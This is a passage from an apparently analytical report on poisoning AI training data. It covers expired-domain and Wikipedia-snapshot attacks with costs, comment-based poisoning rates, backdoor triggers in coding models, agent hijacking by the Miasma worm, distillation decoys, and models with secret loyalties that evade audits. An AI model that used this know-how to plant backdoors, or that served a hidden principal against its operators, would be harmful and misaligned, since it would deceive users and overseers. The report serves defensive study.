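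Records of successful attacks would make more effective poison. If an attacker uses a hidden instruction to take over an agent and the developer later trains on that session, the transcript pairs the attacker's text with the action the attacker wanted, much like the poisoned transcripts in *Kerkoporta*. In that study, 240 such transcripts had no effect in unfamiliar repositories, so an attacker would probably need to take over hundreds of sessions in the same way. The developer would also have to keep those sessions as examples of good work, which is more likely if the agent also finishes the user's task.

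## Field evidence on routes into training data and recorded incidents

In most poisoning experiments, researchers add the poisoned examples to the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to publish them where a developer's crawler will find them, keep them online until it does, and get them past the developer's filters. Several studies have measured parts of this process, mostly on saved copies of web pages to avoid planting anything on real sites.

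### Expired web addresses

Some image datasets are too expensive or legally risky to distribute as copies, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the pictures themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the pictures at those addresses can change after the list is published. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture to everyone who later downloads the dataset.

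Researchers checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and what they cost. They estimated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images it lists. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already expired.

The attack matters only if people still download the lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label the attacker wanted 60% of the time, although only 0.00025% of the images were poisoned.

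The researchers also looked for signs of earlier attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, only one domain matched, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advert. They found nothing malicious among a few thousand domains from LAION-400M either.

Six of the datasets have since published hashes of their images, so a downloader can reject any that have changed. A code dataset published as a list of repositories would have the same weakness as the image lists unless it recorded the exact version of each repository.

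### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia use the snapshots it publishes twice a month, not the live pages. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies the article first, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently.

The program works through the articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could use past snapshots to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They combined these predictions with 18 months of records of how quickly editors reverted bad edits, and calculated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. In the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed because their snapshots run on a more predictable schedule.

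The researchers made no edits, and they expect that account blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. Wikipedia is also a small part of recent training sets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be only about 0.004% of the dataset. But 6.5% of English Wikipedia's millions of articles is far more than the 250 documents that backdoored a model with gibberish.

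### Comments on other people's websites

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines a much broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Its method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

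The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with poison, a short question and answer averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the tools that the makers of Dolma 3 used to extract and filter text. The extraction tool kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed general rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality filter, which leaves about 5.5%. The result is

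0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. This assumes the attacker picks pages at random, including the 97% without comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would succeed about 4% of the time (0.719 × 0.055) and would need roughly 6,300 comments. Inserting the 500,000 documents used for the agent backdoor that worked half the time would still take more than 12 million comments.

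These numbers don't account for spam filters or human moderators, which might remove the comments before a crawler arrived. The researchers posted comments only on their own test copies of WordPress, with default settings that allowed anonymous posts. In a larger sample of pages with comment systems, about 23% let people post without an account. HalfLife is therefore better evidence about what happens to comments that stay online than about how many comments would stay online.

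A planted comment is also much shorter than one of the gibberish documents, so 250 comments might not have the same effect. Poisoning 0.13% of documents affects a much smaller share of the text when the poison in each is only a few dozen words. In the study's own training experiments, the least conspicuous format, with no question-and-answer labels, had almost no effect on the two largest models after fine-tuning, even at a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens.

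The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise the attacker's comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase how often the poisoned pages passed. Pages with their original comments had passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment probably changes the score very little.

Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages before training, which can destroy some kinds of poison. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, random characters survived on only 1.2% of them, while false claims that one brand was better than another survived on 65.3%. When the poison paired a trigger with an answer to a harmful request, the answer survived 70% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%. A backdoor triggered by a rare string would therefore be unlikely to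 get through intact. The technical prose that Hu and colleagues used to teach agents a malicious command might survive more often, as the false claims did, but the rephrasing study didn't include that prose or any code.

Online adverts were not a usable route into training data. The researchers found more than a million advertising slots in saved pages, but none contained an advertiser's text, because adverts load from another company's servers after the page opens. Even when the researchers let the adverts load, the extraction tools could not extract the text.

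### Repositories, model hubs and user feedback

Coding models learn much of their code from repositories, and for this route there is better evidence about filtering than about collection. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested about 1,000 code samples from Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty code and text for AI crawlers, against the public filters for StarCoder2, an open coding model. The filters accepted 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files.

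Three people checked 164 of the code samples by hand and found errors in 66.5%. One program was supposed to save a list if it existed and an empty value otherwise, but the two branches were swapped. The code was valid and looked normal. The filters evidently check how code is written, not whether it works. Checking whether it works would require knowing what each program was for.

The researchers didn't upload the samples to GitHub, so the 93.6% doesn't account for the chance that a developer would collect them as training data. Another tool, Slopinator, already packages faulty code into repositories and uploads them automatically, though filters that favour well-connected projects might reject these repositories.

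Commercial developers may have better filters than those available publicly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says filtering and review make commercial models considerably harder to poison, but gives no measurements. It suggests that specialised models in places like banks and hospitals are easier targets because they use narrower datasets and have fewer checks.

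Sites that share models offer an attacker a more direct route. Fogel and colleagues' tampered files passed the automated scans on Hugging Face, although that doesn't show that a developer would have downloaded them. Outsiders could also tamper with user feedback, since GitHub and Cursor train on what some of their users do. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment that gave a language model a backdoor by poisoning its preference data, the comparisons that teach a model which answers people like better. Hired annotators could deliberately supply poisoned comparisons. The experiment doesn't show how many ratings an attacker could get into a commercial system, or whether the developer would notice a group of accounts all rating the same odd behaviour highly.

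### Campaigns to feed crawlers bad data

Reports of real poisoning often treat publishing poisoned data as equivalent to changing a model. Readers can grade an incident by asking whether anyone has established that poisoned data was online, that it entered a training set, that it changed a model, and that the change harmed someone.

Poison Fountain clearly meets the first standard, because its intent isn't in doubt. Futurism reported that the project says on its website that it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Participating website owners direct AI crawlers to the service, which generates new faulty material for each request. An anonymous insider told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies, but much of the activity seems to come from one developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that this person had written more than half of the posts in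 the project's Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026.

They then searched Common Crawl's six monthly editions from January to June 2026 and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain. All 14 came from the developer's own address, and an independent site that used the service had none in the archive. Leon's scan of an older edition covered 2.67 billion pages. If the 2026 editions are about as large, Poison Fountain accounts for roughly one page in a billion. Its documents contain assorted errors rather than a single trigger paired with a single payload, so they would be unlikely to create a backdoor even if an AI company trained a model on all of them.

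Common Crawl is a source of training data but not a training set. The only output that the study traced into a released training set came from Nepenthes, a tarpit that traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated pages. Common Crawl stored 495 different pages from the Nepenthes maze in the first half of 2026, and a page from early 2025 is in FineWeb, the training set that Hu and colleagues used to pretrain their agents. Nepenthes is mainly meant to waste crawlers' time, and one page of nonsense is very unlikely to have noticeably affected a model.

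More tarpit text may get through filters in future. Public filters passed 16.4% of the tarpit text that the researchers tested, but a trivial change in punctuation raised that share to 91.9%.

The number of people involved is hard to judge. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group about data poisoning with 46,000 followers, but following a group takes little effort. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts in 25 AI forums and found only 151 that proposed or discussed particular poisoning actions or tools, though their search would have missed many posts that didn't name a tool.

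### False pages that chatbots repeat

AdNews also reports that misinformation groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier recounts how a journalist invented a hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters and put himself first. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours after he published it.

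Despite the title of Schneier's post, the speed suggests that the false page reached the answers through live search rather than training. Many chatbots look up web pages while answering, whereas adding a page to a model's training data means collecting it, training the model and releasing a new version. Live search doesn't change the model's weights, so the chatbot should stop repeating the false page once it is gone from the search results. Asking the model the same question with search turned off can help distinguish the two routes.

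### DeepSeek and the text on GitHub

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) believe they found a case that passes that test. They describe it in *Poison in the Pipeline*, a post on the website of Mozilla's 0DIN programme. Pliny, who is known for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), had published a collection of them on GitHub covering more than 25 models. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 dropped its restrictions, without searching the web, in response to a request that mentioned his name and his jailbreaks. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model on his repository and call this a real-world case of data poisoning.

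DeepSeek quite plausibly collected the repository, which was public and well known. But the post includes no confirmation from DeepSeek, and the evidence under its heading "Confirmation" is Figueroa's own statement on X. The model could also have learned about Pliny from news articles and social media.

The larger problem is that a model can know about the jailbreaks without having a backdoor. The request asked the model to break its rules, and such requests sometimes work on models that nobody has poisoned. The post gives no success rate and no comparison with the same request under an invented name. If the invented name worked as well, the repository would not be the cause. Asking the model to complete unusual passages from the repository, with search turned off, would better test whether it had trained on them.

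Whether this was poisoning also depends on Pliny's intention. If the model did learn from jailbreaks that Pliny published for people to use and a crawler happened to collect, the case may be closer to accidental contamination.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. TechNode (2024) reports that the company later sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance said its official projects were unaffected.

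Some accounts of the damage were much more dramatic. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) put the damage at $10 million in its headline, and posts online claimed that the attack had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors. Marketing-Interactive reports that ByteDance denied the claim about the processors.

The allegation against the intern concerns code rather than training examples, although people often cite the incident as data poisoning. It is still relevant because an insider who can alter the training code may also be able to alter the data after the filters have run. The alleged aim was to disrupt a project, and nothing in the reports suggests that the intern tried to plant a backdoor.

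### The Miasma worm

The Miasma worm did proven harm to software developers without poisoning a model. A worm is a malicious program that spreads by itself. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* traces this one to Shai-Hulud, the worm behind the stolen secrets that GitGuardian analysed, and dates its first wave to 1 June 2026. (One of the tools that send crawlers to Poison Fountain is also called Miasma, but it is a different program.)

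Earlier versions of the Miasma worm ran when a developer installed an infected software package. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that the worm also began adding files directly to repositories on 3 June, disguising them as a routine update. The files made several coding tools, including Claude Code, run the malware automatically when a developer opened the project.

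Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that the worm reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories and that GitHub disabled them. The worm kept spreading after that, and ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) describes a wave on 24 June in which the attackers took over one maintainer's account and infected more than 20 package versions in under three seconds.

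None of this changed a model's weights, and using a different model in the same tools would have made no obvious difference. The attackers wanted credentials, which they could use immediately to reach more projects. They could also have used the same access to plant training examples, but they would have had to keep the repositories looking normal for months, whereas the theft quickly drew attention.

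### Grading the incidents

| Incident | Was poison published? | Did it enter a training set? | Did it change a model? | Was anyone harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Not established, though 14 documents are in Common Crawl | Not established | Not established |
| Nepenthes | Nonsense text, meant mainly to waste crawlers' time | Yes, one page in FineWeb | Not established | Not established |
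| False pages repeated by chatbots | Yes | No sign of it, and live search is likelier | No sign of it | Users received false answers |
| Pliny's jailbreaks and DeepSeek-R1 | Jailbreaks, perhaps not meant as poison | Plausible but unconfirmed | Not established | Not established |
| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code on political topics | None identified | Not established | Behaviour observed, cause unknown | Not established |
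| ByteDance intern | No, the allegation concerns code | No | Alleged disruption of a research project | ByteDance claims damages |
| Miasma worm | No, it planted malware | Not established | No sign of it | Yes, through hijacked accounts and repositories |

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed coding model through its training data. The insecure code that CrowdStrike reported from DeepSeek-R1 most resembles the behaviour of a poisoned model, but no one has traced it to poisoned examples. Poison Fountain is the closest in intent, though no one has shown that it affected a model.

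### Why a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

How reassuring this is depends on how likely a real case would be to become public. Suppose attackers had poisoned ten deployed models, and each case had an independent 5% chance of public confirmation. The probability of seeing no confirmed cases would be

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

If each case had a 50% chance, the probability would be about 0.1%, and the absence of cases would be strong evidence that fewer than ten had occurred. Nobody knows the true chance, but for a well-made backdoor it is probably closer to the lower figure.

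One reason is that the behaviour is hard to find without the trigger and hard to tell apart from a clean model's mistakes. Having another model check the code may not help much. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six language models to identify the errors in Poison Fountain's output and measured their agreement with the human verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the three people agreed with one another at 0.92.

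Proving what caused an incident usually requires the training data, which most commercial developers keep private. Researchers could find Poison Fountain in Common Crawl because anyone can search that archive. AI companies that run their own crawlers don't publish what they collect, so their datasets could contain the same poison without outsiders knowing.

Even public records may be too incomplete to check for past attacks. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets but had the original pictures for only one. In LAION-400M, they found about 183 million images that had changed since the first release, nearly all presumably for innocent reasons such as resizing, and they could examine only a sample of the domains. Their search is still better evidence than a lack of reports, because they knew what traces the attack would leave. But they looked for only one kind of attack, only in image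 datasets, and before most of today's coding models existed.

A company that discovers poisoning may also decide not to announce it, because that would alarm customers and could help the attacker improve. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024, but according to Marketing-Interactive it confirmed the dismissal only in response to reports that spread in October. The company had a named suspect and, by its own account, no damage to its products. A developer that found a suspicious pattern in a model's output but had no culprit would have even less reason to go public.

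Recent campaigns may be too new to have produced results. *Poison in the Pipeline* quotes an estimate from an online discussion that planted text takes about six months to show up in a released model. Poison Fountain began around the start of 2026, and a developer may use data from that period for years.

The absence of cases is stronger evidence against crude attacks than against targeted ones. A developer would probably notice indiscriminate poisoning before release, and a backdoor that put the same flaw into thousands of programs would give investigators many examples to compare. An attacker who targets one company and rarely uses the backdoor would leave much less evidence.

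## Threat assessments of states and competitors

An attacker who poisons public training data may wait months to learn whether it worked, which makes the method unattractive to most criminals. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, leave criminal gangs off their list of likely attackers because ransomware and data theft pay better. They think foreign governments are the most likely to tamper with a leading AI model, and that insiders and terrorist groups are moderately likely to try. (They also list AI systems that might one day tamper with their successors.)

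Rival companies aren't on the list, but they are worth considering because AI companies sometimes train on one another's outputs, and a company can influence what a rival's model learns this way.

### Why a state might poison a coding model

A government could use a backdoored coding model to spy, by having it write flaws that let hackers into a foreign ministry's systems. It could also use the model to damage a rival's industry, or to plant flaws and save them for a war. States already pursue these goals by other means. MeriTalk quotes the 2025 US intelligence assessment on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain access to critical infrastructure for attacks during a crisis or conflict. In the next edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reports that China and Russia both continue to "pre-position" themselves in this way.

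There are also precedents for planting subtle errors in a rival's technology. In an essay that preceded *AI Integrity*, Banerjee points to Operation Merlin, in which the CIA fed Iran flawed nuclear weapon designs, and to Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the US and Israel that destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Neither operation involved training data. Banerjee knows of no other successful cases, though he notes that the best operations may have remained secret.

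States can be patient, tolerate failed attempts, and place or recruit insiders. According to the US assessment, North Korea gets IT workers hired at foreign companies under false identities and increasingly uses insiders to get around security measures. It mostly wants money and secrets, but an employee with access to training data would be well placed to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that insiders can study a developer's filters and write examples that pass them. They also suspect that developers check fine-tuning data less carefully than data from the public web. A front company could try to poison training data from outside by selling coding transcripts to a developer.

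A government may not need to deceive developers in its own country to influence their models. Chinese rules on "core socialist values" already affect how Chinese companies train their models. Those rules openly require censorship, and they are not evidence that the government has ordered a hidden backdoor.

An attacker could gain a lot by poisoning a coding model because so many products depend on a few models. Cursor and Cognition both built coding models on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so a backdoor in Kimi could reach the customers of all three companies. A planted flaw would also be hard to tell apart from the mistakes that unpoisoned models make.

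The attacker would still have to find the flaws, and most of the affected code would be private. If the backdoor always produced the same kind of flaw, the attacker would know what to look for, but so would an investigator who noticed the pattern.

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the threat with a fictional attack in 2028. Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials at an AI company, work out what its filters let through, and flood public repositories with poisoned data that would pass them. A coding agent trained on this data then writes exploitable bugs whenever it recognises American software. In his essay, Banerjee doubts that this would go unnoticed, because a backdoor that reacts to all American code would probably show up in testing. An obscure trigger would be easier to hide, but would affect only code that contained it.

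Banerjee and Aarne suggest that spies inside the target companies could add such a trigger to chosen files. But someone who can edit those files could usually add a vulnerability directly. The trigger's advantage is that it might pass review as a harmless variable name and later cause the agent to write flawed code in those files.

### Official assessments

US agencies have published a good deal about how poisoning could happen but little about who might be doing it. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, among others, calls the poisoning of large web datasets "a viable threat from low-resource threat actors". It puts the cost of an effective attack at $60 to $1,000, drawing on the research into expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots. Its discussion of poisoning names no state. An attack that costs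 so little doesn't require a state's resources, so the guidance is better evidence that many people could poison a dataset than that governments are likely to.

Some of the NSA's advice suits crude attacks better than backdoors. For example, the agency considers abrupt, dramatic changes in a model's performance more likely to indicate an attack than gradual ones, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone triggers it. The NSA also advises organisations to ask developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but a developer could honestly do so without having detected poisoned data.

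The 2026 intelligence assessment calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, business and infrastructure networks, and Russia a persistent and advanced one. Its sections on AI and cyber threats don't mention data poisoning. The agencies may know more than they publish, but they have published evidence only that these states want access to American systems. The idea that they would poison a model to get it is an inference. Other governments are at least taking an interest in data poisoning. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, covers the actors behind it in a memo from a project that Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry support.

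According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads US government evaluations of adversaries' AI systems, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". Its evaluations of Chinese models, published under its earlier name, CAISI, mostly measured things other than backdoors and covert behavior.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Weak resistance to hijacking helps attackers from any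 country. It doesn't suggest that DeepSeek planted anything, and none of the key findings concerns a backdoor. The announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the government was promoting a policy as well as reporting results.

Later results don't fit a simple national pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, but that it was less resistant than closed US models to attacks CAISI developed through repeated testing. The assessment covers capabilities, hijacking and safeguards, and lists no test for planted backdoors. CAISI (2026) published only capability and cost results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported on coding, cyber, science and mathematical ability.

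These results neither support nor rule out a backdoor in a Chinese model. Even a dedicated search might not determine whether one exists, because a model can pass any number of black-box tests and still contain a backdoor.

### Rival companies

Poisoning public data would be an imprecise way to sabotage a competitor, because large developers collect much of the same code and the poison could also reach the saboteur's partners and customers. The saboteur could keep its own poisoned files out of its training data, but not every copy or edited version that other people publish. An insider could be more precise but would take a bigger personal risk. Banerjee and Aarne note that an employee who tampered with a model could face prosecution under US espionage or computer-fraud laws. The best-known case of alleged sabotage, at ByteDance, involved an intern with a grievance rather than a rival company.

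A company that puts a backdoor in its own model has full control over the training but much more to lose than an outside attacker. CAISI reports that Z.ai's stock market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. That value depends on future sales, which a confirmed backdoor could wipe out. A company might take the risk if its government insisted.

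Political bias is easier to establish than a backdoor, because evaluators can ask a model many sensitive questions and compare its answers with those of other models. But a model that repeats a government's views about Taiwan doesn't necessarily sabotage code. The closest evidence of a link is that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when requests involve politically sensitive subjects, but the cause is unknown.

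### Distillation and decoy answers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, tool use and coding. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

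Anthropic says that it traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched particular staff, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. Its post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. In the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

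Anthropic's post includes no reply from the three companies. Before Anthropic's allegations, DeepSeek had responded to a similar suspicion involving OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it did not intentionally include OpenAI-generated data in the final phase of pretraining DeepSeek-V3, although web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The statement doesn't mention Claude. In its report on the allegations, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

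The dispute soon involved governments. AP (2026) reported that in an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that a congressional committee had advanced a bill the day before the memo to authorise sanctions against those responsible. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the memo as part of "a New Round of Technology Controls".

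Similar outputs alone do not prove unauthorised copying. DIGIT reports that researchers at Graphistry found the answers of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 unusually close to those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is consistent with distillation, which Z.ai has neither confirmed nor denied. But a model can also learn another's answers from public web pages, as DeepSeek described.

All of these are allegations of copying, not of poisoning. But a company whose model is being copied can plant decoys in its rival's training data if it can recognise the rival's accounts. A harmless decoy might teach the rival's model a secret response that later proves the copying, which is close to the purpose of *Winter Soldier*, while a hostile one might teach it to write bad code.

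Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. Its post doesn't explain how the safeguards work or mention decoys. A company could make copying less useful without planting anything, for example by showing less of the model's reasoning.

Suppose a company put a decoy in one of every 10,000 answers it sent to suspicious accounts. A rival that collected 13 million answers would receive

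13,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,300 decoys,

slightly more than the 1,200 poisoned transcripts in *Kerkoporta*'s larger dose. In that experiment, though, the poison made up a quarter of the training data, and here it would make up 0.01%. The rival might also filter the answers or run the code before training on it.

Honest customers could suffer too. If the company handled 10 billion honest requests in the same period and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, or 10 million, about 1,000 of those customers would receive a decoy. This might not matter if the decoy contained only a harmless watermark, but deliberately selling broken code to 1,000 customers would be a serious problem for the company.

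The damage could spread to other models built on the rival's. For example, a hostile decoy aimed at Moonshot could affect American programmers who use Cursor's or Cognition's models.

A company might prefer decoys that a rival couldn't recognise. In his essay, Banerjee describes an experiment on "subliminal learning" in which a model instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This worked only when both models shared a base model, and competitors' models usually don't. Decoys for a competitor would therefore probably need to contain the intended lesson in a more ordinary form, which a filter might detect.

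### Theft, tampering and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne argue that developers neglect integrity, the protection of models against tampering. Companies have a strong reason to keep their models running because outages cost money immediately. RAND, a research organisation, has described the threats and defences for weight theft in detail, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering. Better protection against theft wouldn't prevent data poisoning, because an attacker can poison public code without access to the stored weights.

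However, a neglected attack isn't necessarily a likely one. Banerjee and Aarne cite Pliny's supposed backdoor in DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that such attacks are already happening, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it. In his essay, Banerjee describes a similar case involving Grok 4, which was trained on X posts that included many of Pliny's jailbreaks, but he says there is no evidence that Pliny intended it as an attack. He also found no good evidence that the Pravda network, some 150 Russian websites that publish articles for AI crawlers, had changed any model through the model's training data.

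*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, describes secret loyalties as the most serious form of tampering. A model with a secret loyalty advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. The actor, or principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies secret loyalties by two measures. Activation breadth ranges from a single narrow trigger to the model continually judging for itself when to act. Action breadth ranges from one fixed action to whatever the model thinks would help its principal. A backdoor that adds one kind of flaw when it sees a particular variable name is narrow on both measures. A coding agent with a broad loyalty might weaken one company's encryption and leave a flaw useful to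 its principal unrepaired at another, without anyone having specified either action.

Banerjee and Aarne consider broad loyalties the gravest long-term threat, but in June 2026 they thought models were not yet capable enough to scheme on someone's behalf. Banerjee's concern assumes that training can reliably give a model a particular disposition and that it is hard to prove the model has it. He finds both assumptions plausible but is "fairly uncertain". If training were that reliable, it would also help a developer remove a loyalty, if the developer knew about it.

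*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train early versions of secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that these evade black-box audits. It also mentions a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This doesn't in itself show that anyone trained the model to be loyal to that person.

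Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. A chief executive could order the training, so the filters that stop an outsider's poisoned data would offer no protection. Banerjee (2026) is somewhat more hopeful in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, arguing that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do.

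### Cheaper ways to attack software

An attacker who wants to get into a company's systems usually has easier options than poisoning a model. Stolen credentials are plentiful and work immediately. The attacker can also poison a dependency, an outside software package that a program relies on, as the Miasma worm did.

| | Poisoned dependency | Model poisoned through public data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One maintainer's account, or a new package that people adopt | In experiments, 250 documents for gibberish and about 500,000 for an agent's command that worked half the time, before any losses to filters |
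| Aim | Projects that install the package, and the code can check where it is running | Anyone who uses the model and sets off the trigger |
| Delay | Seconds to days | Months |
| Deniability | Poor for obvious malware, better for a subtle bug | Good, since the flaw looks like the model's own mistake, though investigators might trace the poisoned files |
| Clean-up | Remove the bad version and find the projects that installed it | Retrain or withdraw the model, and check the code it wrote |

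A hypothetical comparison shows how the extra steps add up. Suppose a state wants to get into one particular company, and every step of either attack has an even chance of success. With a dependency, the state must take over a maintainer's account, the company must install the bad version before anyone removes it, and the code must run without being blocked. The chance of success is

0.5³ = 12.5%.

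To use a poisoned model, the state needs a developer to collect the poison and the filters to pass it. Training must then create the backdoor, and later training must leave it in place. Finally, the company must use the model, the trigger must come up, and the flaw must get past review. The chance is

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%,

so the dependency is 16 times as likely to work. The real chances would differ from step to step. Public filters, for example, accepted nearly all of Poison Fountain's code samples but few of the pages with planted comments.

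A state might still be interested, because the first four steps succeed or fail for every potential victim at once. By this calculation, they have a 6.25% chance of producing a working backdoor, which could then affect one in eight of the companies the state cares about. If a state made ten independent attempts over several years, which is longer than most criminals would wait, it would have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once.

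Deniability is a weaker advantage of model poisoning than it first appears, because an attacker can also submit a flaw that looks like a mistake to an open-source project, without waiting for anyone to train a model. If investigators traced a poisoned model to a state, that state would face the diplomatic costs and possible retaliation that Banerjee and Aarne describe. Uncertain attribution can also hurt innocent developers, who may be unable to prove that nobody planted the flaws in the code their models write.

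A state that controls the developer does not have to get poison collected and past the filters, and it can test the backdoor before release. If this makes the first four steps certain to succeed, only the last three remain uncertain, and the chance of success against the chosen company rises to 12.5%, the same as for the dependency. The developer would be risking its whole business for that chance.

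## Trials of defences

A poisoned example has to get into a dataset, change a model and then cause harm. Defenders can intervene at each stage by checking the data before training, inspecting or repairing the finished model, or limiting what the model can do in use. Researchers have measured how well some of these defences work, mostly against backdoors they planted themselves. Support for the others, including most ways of containing an agent, comes from reasoning and from experience with ordinary software.

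### Records and signatures

One basic defence is to check that a dataset or model is the one its publisher released. The publisher lists a hash of each file in a manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key, so anyone can check that neither the files nor the list has changed. In *Lazare, veni foras*, the paper behind the Lazarus attack, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model's manifest also record its earlier versions and any fine-tuning. They mention C2PA, a standard first developed to authenticate media that now also covers models and training datasets.

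Signatures, like the hashes now published with some image datasets, expose files swapped after release. They would also reveal that an attacker had overwritten a model in storage, provided the owner keeps checking the file after the first download. But as Zeng and colleagues say, provenance establishes who signed something and whether it has changed, "not whether it is safe".

Good records also help after poisoned code is discovered. If a developer finds one planted function and knows which account every file came from, it can remove everything else from that account and work out which checkpoints were trained on that account's files.

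### Cleaning code before training

Deduplication removes repeated files, so it works against an attacker who uploads the same function 250 times. It also removes the copies that other programmers make. It is much less effective against poison that a language model has rewritten in dozens of styles, as in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment.

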